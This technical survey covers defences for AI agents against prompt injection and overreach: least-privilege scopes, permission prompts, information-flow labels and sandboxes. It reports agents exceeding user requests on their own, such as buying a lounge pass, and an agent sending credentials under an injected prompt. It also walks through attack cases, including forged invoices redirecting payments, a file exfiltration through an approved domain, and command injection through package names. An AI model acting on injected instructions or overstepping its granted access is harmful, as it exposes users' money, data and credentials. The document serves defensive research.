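*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examined 6,137 real MCP servers and found insecure authorisation in 46.4% of them, including many popular ones. Typically, once a server has been authorised, it keeps acting without checking who is calling. A narrow token limits what such a server can do but doesn't stop the wrong caller from using the server.

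### Finding the smallest set of scopes

The narrowest suitable scopes can be hard to identify. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can each be called with more than one scope, and scope names can be misleading. The MiniScope system works out the scopes for each task and keeps the agent within them.

Zhu and colleagues first build a permission hierarchy from each service's public documentation. They place scope A below scope B if B permits every method that A permits and at least one more. Scopes that permit the same methods share a place, even if they expose different data. For example, read-only access to public events shares a place with read-only access to the user's own events.

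When the user sets a task, the agent submits a plan of the methods it intends to call. A solver then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

subject to, for each planned call: Σ x(v) ≥ 1, counting only the scopes v that cover that call

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 otherwise. A scope covers a call if the service accepts that scope for the call, or if the scope is above an accepted one in the hierarchy. The weight of a scope is the number of methods it permits, although a developer can substitute another measure.

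As an illustration, suppose an invented mail service has three scopes. "Read" permits 12 methods, "send" permits 2, and "full" permits 40, including all the others. The user asks the agent to answer an email, so the plan contains one reading call and one sending call. The solver has to minimise

12 · x(read) + 2 · x(send) + 40 · x(full)

subject to x(read) + x(full) ≥ 1 for the reading call and x(send) + x(full) ≥ 1 for the sending call.

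| Scopes selected | Cost | Covers reading | Covers sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 2 | No | Yes |
| Read | 12 | Yes | No |
| Read and send | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Full | 40 | Yes | Yes |

Adding a narrow scope to "full" would only increase the total weight, so the solver chooses "read" and "send", which have a total weight of 14. If the agent later plans to delete a message, which only "full" allows, the solver treats the scopes already granted as fixed and requests "full" as well.

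The cost is a rough guide to danger. Deleting a message counts no more than reading one, and a method counts twice if two selected scopes both permit it. Suppose two narrow scopes permit 30 methods each and have 20 in common. The pair has a cost of 60, so it ranks behind a single scope that permits 50 methods, even though the pair permits only 40 different ones.

### Credentials outside the agent

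MiniScope starts with no permissions. When a plan needs a new scope, the user can refuse it or allow it once, for the current session, or permanently. Session grants expire when the session ends, so unless the user chooses "always allow", permissions don't accumulate as they do under the MCP rule.

The agent receives a session token that works only with MiniScope and never holds the user's real credentials. MiniScope intercepts each call, checks it against the granted scopes and, if it passes, forwards it with the real credential attached. Without this separation, an agent steered by injected instructions could submit a harmless plan, collect the credential and then use it for something else.

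In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event and grants it read-only access. The email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for full access to the mailbox. If the user finds this odd and refuses, the task stops. But a user who expects to grant a new permission, because replying requires one, may well agree.

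### What the MiniScope tests measured

Zhu and colleagues used the documentation of ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Notion and Zoom, and had a language model write requests for them. They compared MiniScope's solver with language models that chose the scopes directly. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest sufficient set of scopes in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, did so in 20% to 34%. Newer models would probably do better, but a developer has little reason to use one for a problem that a solver can solve exactly. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. Choosing scopes with a model cost about six cents extra per request in the hardest setting.

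The solver also found six real connectors, four in ChatGPT and two in Claude, whose scopes permitted more than their tools needed.

| Connector | Methods permitted by the requested scopes | Methods permitted by the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
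| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

In 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only tools but requested scopes that allowed it to change and delete mail. An injected instruction could not have used the extra rights through those tools, because it can do only what both the tools and the credential allow. The extra rights matter if someone steals the token, or if the company later adds a deletion tool that the old consent already covers. The connector may have changed since then.

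To estimate how often users would see a prompt, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write three months of typical Gmail requests and then simulated several kinds of user. MiniScope showed a confirmation prompt for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user. This range evidently excludes the simulated user who always chose "always allow", because that user had granted everything after the first few requests. Because all the users were simulated, the test doesn't measure whether real people would read the prompts.

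MiniScope guarantees that every executed call falls within the scopes granted at that moment. Zhu and colleagues did not measure attack success, and they acknowledge that MiniScope does not stop attacks that stay within a granted scope, such as making the agent call another permitted method or use different arguments. In the invented mail service, an agent with permission to read and send could forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

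### A scope has no amount and no recipient

Smaller scopes would not easily close this gap. As Sharma and colleagues explain, a scope names a type of action, such as a bank transfer, but not the amount or the recipient. A bank could offer a scope for transfers up to $500, but an agent told to pay $100 could still pay $499. If the bank also divided its scopes by recipient, it would need one for each combination of limit and recipient. And no scope defined in advance can express "a quarter of my balance at another bank".

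The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests lets an application request permission for exact values. But each call then needs its own permission, so the user again has to approve every step.

Sharma and colleagues propose letting the user's task determine what the agent is permitted to do. Each service uses a language model to translate the task into the call it should expect. If the user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but refuses $101, or $100 to anyone else, unless the user explicitly approves it.

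On the paper's own benchmark, built from AgentDojo, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. The paper assumes that the user's request is unambiguous and that each service translates it correctly. Every service would also have to adopt the system and receive the user's request, which some users may not want to show their bank. The system would presumably not stop payment of a forged bill, because the task would then imply paying the attacker's account.

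### What a person can judge from a prompt

Until services adopt something like this, the user often has to judge the details. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026. Most of them either prompted the user frequently or had a model review actions with little transparency or user control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

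A person can often tell whether an action fits the task if the prompt describes the action clearly, but prompts often don't. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

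The same paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do (a few reports had both problems). The sample contains only cases of damage, so it can't show how often approval prompts prevent it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 67.3% were less likely to approve an action that did not fit the task. Those habits would help against some injected instructions. But only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. One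 interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". People tend to overstate their care in surveys, so the real figures may be worse.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) observed how 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

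People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions, about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. A standing rule protects people from a hasty decision only if they choose "never".

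Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since people most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The study also did not test whether people notice injected instructions, because the agent overreached on its own. An attacker can word an injected instruction to look like part of the task.

### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, but people who use coding agents all day see many more. The largest published data on these prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they give plans more thought, although they may reject a plan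 for poor engineering rather than danger.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. That may partly explain the low overall rate, but it does not obviously explain why the rate fell as prompts accumulated.

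Yan's participants did much better, perhaps because they saw fewer prompts and each one explained the consequences. The two studies' tasks and participants are too different for us to tell how much either factor helped.

Many people avoid permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules permitted any Python program, which is close to permitting everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose as they used the product more.

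In August 2026 Anthropic responded by having a second model review each call by default in new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. This "auto mode" blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it, but it still missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

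Anthropic also commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the automatic reviewer helps, because only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with permission prompts bypassed. The effect of automatic review is clearer in OpenAI's product, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer.

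People probably review best when prompts are rare and concern something they can judge. Progent's approval rule for policy updates and ServiceNow's supervised mode for its riskiest tools both reduce the number of prompts. MiniScope also reduces prompts by asking about scopes instead of single calls, but each approval then covers more. If a user grants permission for the session to send mail, they will see no further prompt when an injected instruction changes the recipient.

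Asking again before each email would at least show the user the address. But unless the application has recorded where an unfamiliar address came from, the user can't tell whether it is the courier's, taken from a genuine message, or an attacker's, taken from a planted one.

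## Tracking where data came from before allowing an action

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay a courier's invoice that arrived by email. The email is forged, and the account number in it belongs to an attacker. The assistant calls the right tool, the token's scope covers payments, the amount is below the limit, and the employee is allowed to pay invoices. Unless the company allows payments only to a fixed list of accounts, the call passes every check and the attacker gets the money.

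The forged invoice doesn't need to contain an instruction. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that an agent can follow exactly the steps the user intended and still pay an attacker who chose one of the values. The useful clue is that the account number came from an outsider's email, not from the employee or the company's records. Information-flow control records that origin and uses it to decide whether a tool call may run.

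### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as a program uses the data. Computer scientists worked out the theory in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents with tools. Each label in the paper has an integrity part, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which can list the people who may read it.

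When a program derives a value z from two others, x and y, the new label takes the stricter value of each part:

z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the assistant writes a note comparing the invoice with the company's supplier records:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Account number in the emailed invoice | Untrusted | Employee, sender |
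| Account number in the supplier records | Trusted | Employee, finance director |
| Note comparing the two | Untrusted | Employee |

Text also keeps its source's trust label when a model rewrites it. A summary of an untrusted email is untrusted, so an attacker can't get a more trusted label for the email's contents by having the assistant paraphrase them.

Ordinary code can then apply two rules before each call. The integrity rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality rule allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. The integrity rule blocks the payment because the account number is untrusted. The confidentiality rule would stop the assistant from emailing the comparison note to the invoice's sender, even in response to an injected instruction.

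The labels also have to persist when the agent saves data. Girrens and Wang describe an employee who has the agent save an invoice's details on Monday and asks it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent saves the account number without its label, nothing on Tuesday marks the number as coming from the invoice rather than from the agent's own knowledge. Their system stores the label with the value and restores both.

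### How FIDES handles the invoice

An ordinary agent with labels soon becomes useless. The model reads its whole conversation before each step, so a single untrusted email makes everything it does afterwards untrusted, and the integrity rule then refuses every consequential call. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES that avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. With the invoice, it would work like this:

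1. FIDES labels the system prompt and the employee's request as trusted.
2. The planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, asks to read the email. The mail tool returns the email with a label on each field, and the body is untrusted.
3. Adding the body to the conversation would make the conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
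4. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to find the account number in that variable. FIDES puts the answer in a new variable, also untrusted.
5. The planner requests a payment to the account in the new variable. FIDES fills in the number, with its label, and checks the call against the policy.

If the email also contained an instruction to forward the inbox, the planner would never read it. The second model would read it but can't call tools, so the most it could do is return a wrong account number.

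Sometimes the planner has to know what a text contains before it can choose its next step. It can open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label. FIDES also lets the planner require the second model to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and the label records that format. A policy can then let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. The attacker still controls that bit. If the planner asks whether an invoice is overdue and pays only if it is, a forger can write "overdue" on a fake invoice to get it paid.

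FIDES tracks the data that ends up in a call, but not what an outsider can infer from which calls the agent makes. If the assistant emails the courier only when the company's balance is above a certain level, the email itself reveals that the balance is above that level. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because blocking them would rule out too many ordinary actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and that such leaks can be made efficient.

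### What the AgentDojo results cover

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks off, because the planner could still open a variable and act on its contents. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with the checks on, or against the ordinary agent once it had the same labels and checks. Hiding text in variables therefore mainly helps the agent keep working while the checks are enforced.

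The result of zero successful attacks depends on some choices the researchers made. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which they discounted after inspecting the results by hand. Their reasons for discounting results across the different agents were mostly sound. For example, the scorer sometimes counted a call that the policy had blocked. The labels are a bigger concern, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it, and a company has no such list of the fields its attackers will target.

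The payment rule in the FIDES tests was also weaker than the integrity rule above. It checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments, so FIDES as tested would pay the forged invoice as long as the planner had not opened the email. The integrity rule would block that payment, along with every genuine invoice whose account number appears only in an email.

The table shows the share of legitimate tasks completed with no attack present, averaged over AgentDojo's four environments.

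| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that, under the same checks, FIDES beats the ordinary agent by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with o1, an early reasoning model. A company running an unprotected agent would care more about the drop from the first row to the last, which is 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1.

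The two models failed tasks for different reasons. GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, for instance by confusing their names, and lost 24 points before any policy applied. o1 lost only 6 points that way, but lost another 17 once the policy checks applied. Newer models will presumably handle variables even better, but they still can't complete a task that the policy forbids, and many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says.

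### Separating the planner from the reader

The second model in FIDES, which has no tools, comes from the dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, develops this pattern further. A privileged model, the planner, reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, the reader, extracts facts from untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

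For the invoice, the program would fetch the email, have the reader extract the account number and amount, and pass both to the payment tool. As with Shavit's fixed plans, text in the email can't add a step. FIDES is more flexible because its planner chooses one step at a time and may open a variable when it has to. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the split in another way, by letting the reader call tools too and using labels to restrict those calls once the reader has seen untrusted data.

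The split protects the sequence of steps but not the values passed between them. The reader model can still return the attacker's account number, and a fixed program will send money to it. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and a short policy function checks this record just before each call. A policy function for payments could refuse any account number that came from the reader model.

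### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL detects a forbidden call only when the program reaches it. By then, the agent may have made many model calls and changed other records. CaMeLoT adds a check after the program is written and before it runs.

It first turns the program into a map of every path that execution could take, including both branches of each condition. It then marks each variable by origin, and a value computed from several others takes the least trusted origin among them. Finally, a model checker, a program that searches all the paths for a violation, tests the map against a set of rules. The rule for payments is:

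on every path, at every step: if the step calls send_money, neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted

"Tainted" covers anything from an untrusted source, and anything whose origin CaMeLoT can't determine in advance. The invoice program breaks the rule, so CaMeLoT rejects it before the agent fetches the email. The model checker also returns the path that led to the violation, which the planner can use to revise the program. A revised version might take the account number from the supplier records and the amount from the original purchase order.

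Because the check covers the whole program, its rules can also govern the order of steps. One rule in the paper requires approval before a security agent disconnects a computer from the network, and another requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. A function that checks one call at a time can't easily express either rule. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans to test rules like these. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can enforce a wider range of rules, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two systems.

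CaMeLoT can't replace the checks at run time, because some facts don't exist until then, such as who currently has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on the 97 legitimate tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. Of the other 75, both systems made the same decision on 59, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. The comparison included no injected text, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

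Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, also checks a complete plan in advance, but it ends the task if the plan is rejected. They worry that a planner with feedback could keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. This seems less serious for CaMeLoT, because its planner has read nothing from an attacker when it revises the plan. A more likely failure is a revised plan that satisfies the rules but no longer does what the user asked. To catch this, CaMeLoT has an optional step that derives requirements from the user's request. The step identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks.

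### Labelling every source

All these systems need someone to decide how far to trust each source, which is awkward for email. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although one of them may have shared it more widely. Mail servers can often authenticate the sender's address, but the contents may still be unsafe if someone has broken into the sender's mailbox.

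Overly cautious labels cause "label explosion", which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as labels spreading until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer distinguish anything. The paper suggests that authenticated sources, such as signed documentation, could justify narrower labels.

Another way to limit the damage is to require trusted data only for the arguments that direct a tool's action. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool argument a role. Outside text may fill an argument that only carries content, such as the body of an email, but not one that directs the action, such as the recipient. The invoice could then supply the payment's reference line but not its account number.

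PACT stopped every attack on AgentDojo with the three strongest models tested, and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of legitimate tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than the PACT paper's version of CaMeL. The paper also criticises FIDES for judging each call as a whole, but this is true only of the paper's own simplified copy of FIDES. In the original FIDES paper, Costa and colleagues describe the same distinction between a trusted recipient and an untrusted message.

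Fan and colleagues also tried to automate the labelling. On 20 real MCP tools, their software assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments but correctly identified the origin of data only 77.4% of the time. PACT uses the more cautious label when the right one is uncertain, so some of these errors only block legitimate work. Errors that label an outsider's text as trusted are dangerous, and Fan and colleagues consider excessive trust in tool outputs the most important remaining failure.

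### When the next step has to come from the email

A label records where data came from, not whether it is true. The courier's genuine invoice and the forged one have the same label, so a strict rule blocks both.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano as the model. It completed 53.0% of the legitimate tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks stopped about 53% of all runs, typically because the plan passed an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted input. They prevented only four successful attacks out of 949, because the fixed plan had already defeated almost all the attacks, which work mainly by planting instructions. The label checks are meant to catch forged values, and this test provides little evidence of how often those would get through.

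*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to label-based systems. Many real agents ask a person before every consequential action, but the benchmark lets the unprotected agent act freely. If both kinds of agent must ask whenever they can't show that an action is safe, labels reduce the number of requests, because the agent needs approval only for calls that break a rule. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that sought approval for every consequential call finished 24.3% of tasks without human help, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Prudentia, the agent introduced in the paper, reached 59.1% because it takes the rules into account when planning.

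Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which makes it trusted from then on. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the user overlooks an injected instruction in the email, endorsing the email makes the instruction trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would catch malicious actions, but the experiments on permission prompts give little reason to expect that.

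For the invoice, it would be safer to endorse only the account number, after the employee has checked it with the courier by phone. PACT similarly lets a trusted procedure certify a value for one role without involving a person, and the value keeps its original label for every other purpose. A program that finds the same account number in the supplier records could certify it as the payment's recipient. The assistant could then pay known suppliers automatically, leaving only new or changed account numbers for someone to check.

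### Rebuilding the agent

A developer can add the per-call checks described earlier to a finished product by placing a proxy in front of its tools. But tracking where data came from requires changes inside the agent, because when a payment request reaches the proxy, nothing in the account number shows whether it came from the supplier records or a stranger's email.

To keep that information, Costa and colleagues wrapped AgentDojo's tools in code that labels their results, and wrote a long system prompt explaining variables to the planner. Each question to the second model adds time and expense. CaMeL's planner has to express every task as a restricted program, and CaMeLoT's checker can't handle some ordinary operations, such as changing a list in place. A company that buys its assistant from a vendor usually can't make these changes itself, so unless the vendor builds in the tracking, the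 company has to rely on narrow credentials and per-call checks.

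## Sandboxing the functions and code that a model runs

Per-call checks work badly for a tool that runs code. Suppose an employee asks the support assistant for a chart of refunds by month. The assistant exports a year of tickets to a file, writes a short Python program and passes it to a tool called "run code". As with a command-line tool, the name doesn't show what the program will do. A check on the arguments would have to predict the program's behavior, which can depend on data the program reads only after it starts.

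A tool that runs code can make almost any call, so it does little to limit what the assistant can do. Developers can instead set limits with a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do regardless of its code. The operating system or virtual machine software blocks a forbidden read or connection when the program attempts it, so nobody has to predict the attempt. Developers can also sandbox an ordinary tool, such as an MCP server, in case it has a flaw.

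### What each boundary leaves open

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code's sandbox lets the commands it runs read files but write only inside the workspace, the folder the agent is working in. An injected instruction can still change anything in that folder. In the refund example, it could falsify the chart or copy a customer's complaint into the caption. The developer can prevent the copying by exporting only dates and amounts. A coding agent is harder to restrict this way because it has to edit the project it works on. If a developer later runs the altered project outside the sandbox, the altered code runs with the developer's own permissions.

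Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can access only the folder that the user selects. It can open the folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The code that enforces such a limit has to follow any link to its real destination before checking the path, because a link inside the folder can point to a file outside it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. If it restricts only files, an agent following injected instructions can send out any secret it can read. If it restricts only the network, the agent may be able to change files outside the sandbox and use them to escape. Claude Code's sandboxed commands reach the internet through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved domains. Injected instructions can still make the agent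 connect to any domain on the list.

One program can start others, so a sandbox's limits have to cover those too. Claude Code's sandbox does this for the commands the model runs, but Anthropic notes that the agent's built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the user's machine. If an injected instruction leads the model to call one of them, the sandbox does not restrict that call. To cover them as well, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

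Code can also run before the protection starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, a downloaded project could include a hook that ran at start-up. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user trusts the folder before it processes the settings.

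Code inside a sandbox can't steal a password that is kept outside it. The web version of Claude Code keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and puts a limited substitute inside. A proxy checks the substitute and the requested operation, for example that the agent is sending code only to the agreed branch, and then attaches the real token. An injected instruction could still make the agent put bad code on that branch. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex instead makes secrets available while a set-up script installs the project's software, and removes them before the agent starts work.

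**Lifetime.** When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat, its files last for one session. Similarly, AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* says that AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine, then shuts it down and wipes its memory when the session ends. That removes anything an attacker left in the machine, but it can't recall an email or undo a change to an outside database. Many agents also keep notes or project files between sessions, and Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in one of these reloads every time the agent starts.

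AgentCore runs each session in its own microVM, which keeps one customer's code away from another's. It does not check which user a session belongs to, because AWS leaves that to the customer's application. If the application mistakenly gives two employees the same session, the second may find the first one's files. Even when each user has a separate session, an injected instruction can use everything that user has brought into it.

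### Vendor defaults and their effect on prompts

The table shows the starting settings that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for four products.

| Product | Where code runs | Where it can write | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | User's machine, under operating-system limits | Workspace | Denied unless approved |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's desktop | Selected folder, if the user allows writing | Approved destinations |
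| Codex on a user's machine | User's machine, under operating-system limits | Workspace | None |
| Codex in the cloud | Container run by OpenAI | Inside the container | None once the agent starts work |

When Anthropic launched Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, users had to turn it on with a command, so the first row applied only to those who had done so. Users can loosen most of these settings. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets it reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

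In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This is useful because Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as prompts accumulated. But the reduction measures convenience, not attacks prevented. The prompts disappear because commands inside the sandbox run without human review, so the change improves safety only if the sandbox's boundary is secure and the folder holds nothing too valuable to lose.

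In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine work but also asked the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the request came from the legitimate user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would work in this case, namely a file boundary that hides the credentials and a network rule that blocks the upload.

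The weak point in Claude Code's sandbox is that a program outside it decides whether each command runs inside. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can let a command run without the sandbox. This risk is more tolerable for developers, who can usually understand a command, than for the office workers who use Cowork. The first version of Cowork therefore ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, where no component had the authority to let a command run outside it.

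That design was unreliable because if the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no agent. Anthropic moved the loop that calls the model outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside, and it considers the loss of security minimal. It also moved out the MCP servers that run on the user's own computer, partly because some of them need access to other programs there. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software the user installs, and leaves a company's administrators to decide which ones to allow.

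Isolation also makes an agent harder to watch. Companies commonly run security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer, but that software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, though Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Data that leaves by a permitted route

A sandbox can detect that a program is contacting the company's mail server, but not whether an email should go to its recipient. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can send confidential data in a plausible email. That email goes to the same mail server as a legitimate one, so telling them apart requires a check on the recipient or a record of where the data came from.

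Anthropic had this problem in Cowork. The agent has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the approved list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain an injected instruction and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instruction and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved.

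Anthropic now recommends treating each approved domain as a grant of every function available there, which in this case included uploading files to anyone's account. It had previously treated the list as a filter on destinations. To fix the problem, Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. Anthropic had to put the check inside the machine because its servers could not tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers' requests.

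The same reasoning applies to a company that lets its support assistant's code contact a file-sharing site. The approved address covers the company's account and every stranger's account there. Unless a proxy can distinguish between these accounts, the company should assume that an injected instruction can make the code publish anything it can read. For the refund chart, the code needs no network access, and blocking it entirely is easier than judging each request.

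### One execution environment for many chatbots

Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service for building customer-service chatbots, lets developers add their own Python to a chatbot in pieces called Code Blocks. According to Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), all chatbots with Code Blocks in the same Google Cloud project shared one execution environment, so their code was not separated. Google ran the environment, and customers could not inspect or control it.

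The security company found that code from one chatbot could overwrite a file that ran the Code Blocks of all the others. An attacker could then read customers' conversations and make the chatbots send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password. The environment also had unrestricted internet access, even when the customer had set up Google's network perimeter to keep data in. Google's logs did not record the altered file.

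This attack was not an injection and required permission to edit at least one of the chatbots. According to The Hacker News (2026), that limits the realistic attackers to an insider or someone using a developer's stolen account. But companies may grant this permission freely because it seems to cover only a chatbot's content, when in practice it allowed the holder to run code alongside every other chatbot in the project. For example, a contractor who could edit a chatbot that gives opening hours could have read conversations with the one that handles medical claims.

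Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed it in June. Both companies say they know of no real attack.

### Cloud credentials inside AWS's sandbox

In AWS's case, the injected commands stayed inside the sandbox. AgentCore includes Code Interpreter, which runs an agent's code in a microVM. A helper function in AWS's software kit installs Python packages there. It put each package name into a text command that the sandbox then ran. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust found it could disguise a command as a package name and so run its own commands in the sandbox.

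The helper checked the names against a list of forbidden characters, but the list was incomplete. In April 2026, AWS replaced it with a pattern that names had to match (Smith, 2026, *A Package Name Was All It Took*). BeyondTrust found that the pattern still accepted some dangerous names. In July, AWS tightened the pattern and began quoting each name so that the sandbox reads it as text. Quoting is the more robust fix because, as with parameterised queries, the developer no longer has to anticipate every dangerous value.

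BeyondTrust's commands could not leave the microVM, but they could read temporary credentials that AWS had placed inside it. The credentials belonged to the execution role that a customer can attach to Code Interpreter to give its code rights in other AWS services. An outsider could read the credentials this way only by influencing a package name, and only if the customer had attached a role and was using a vulnerable version of the kit.

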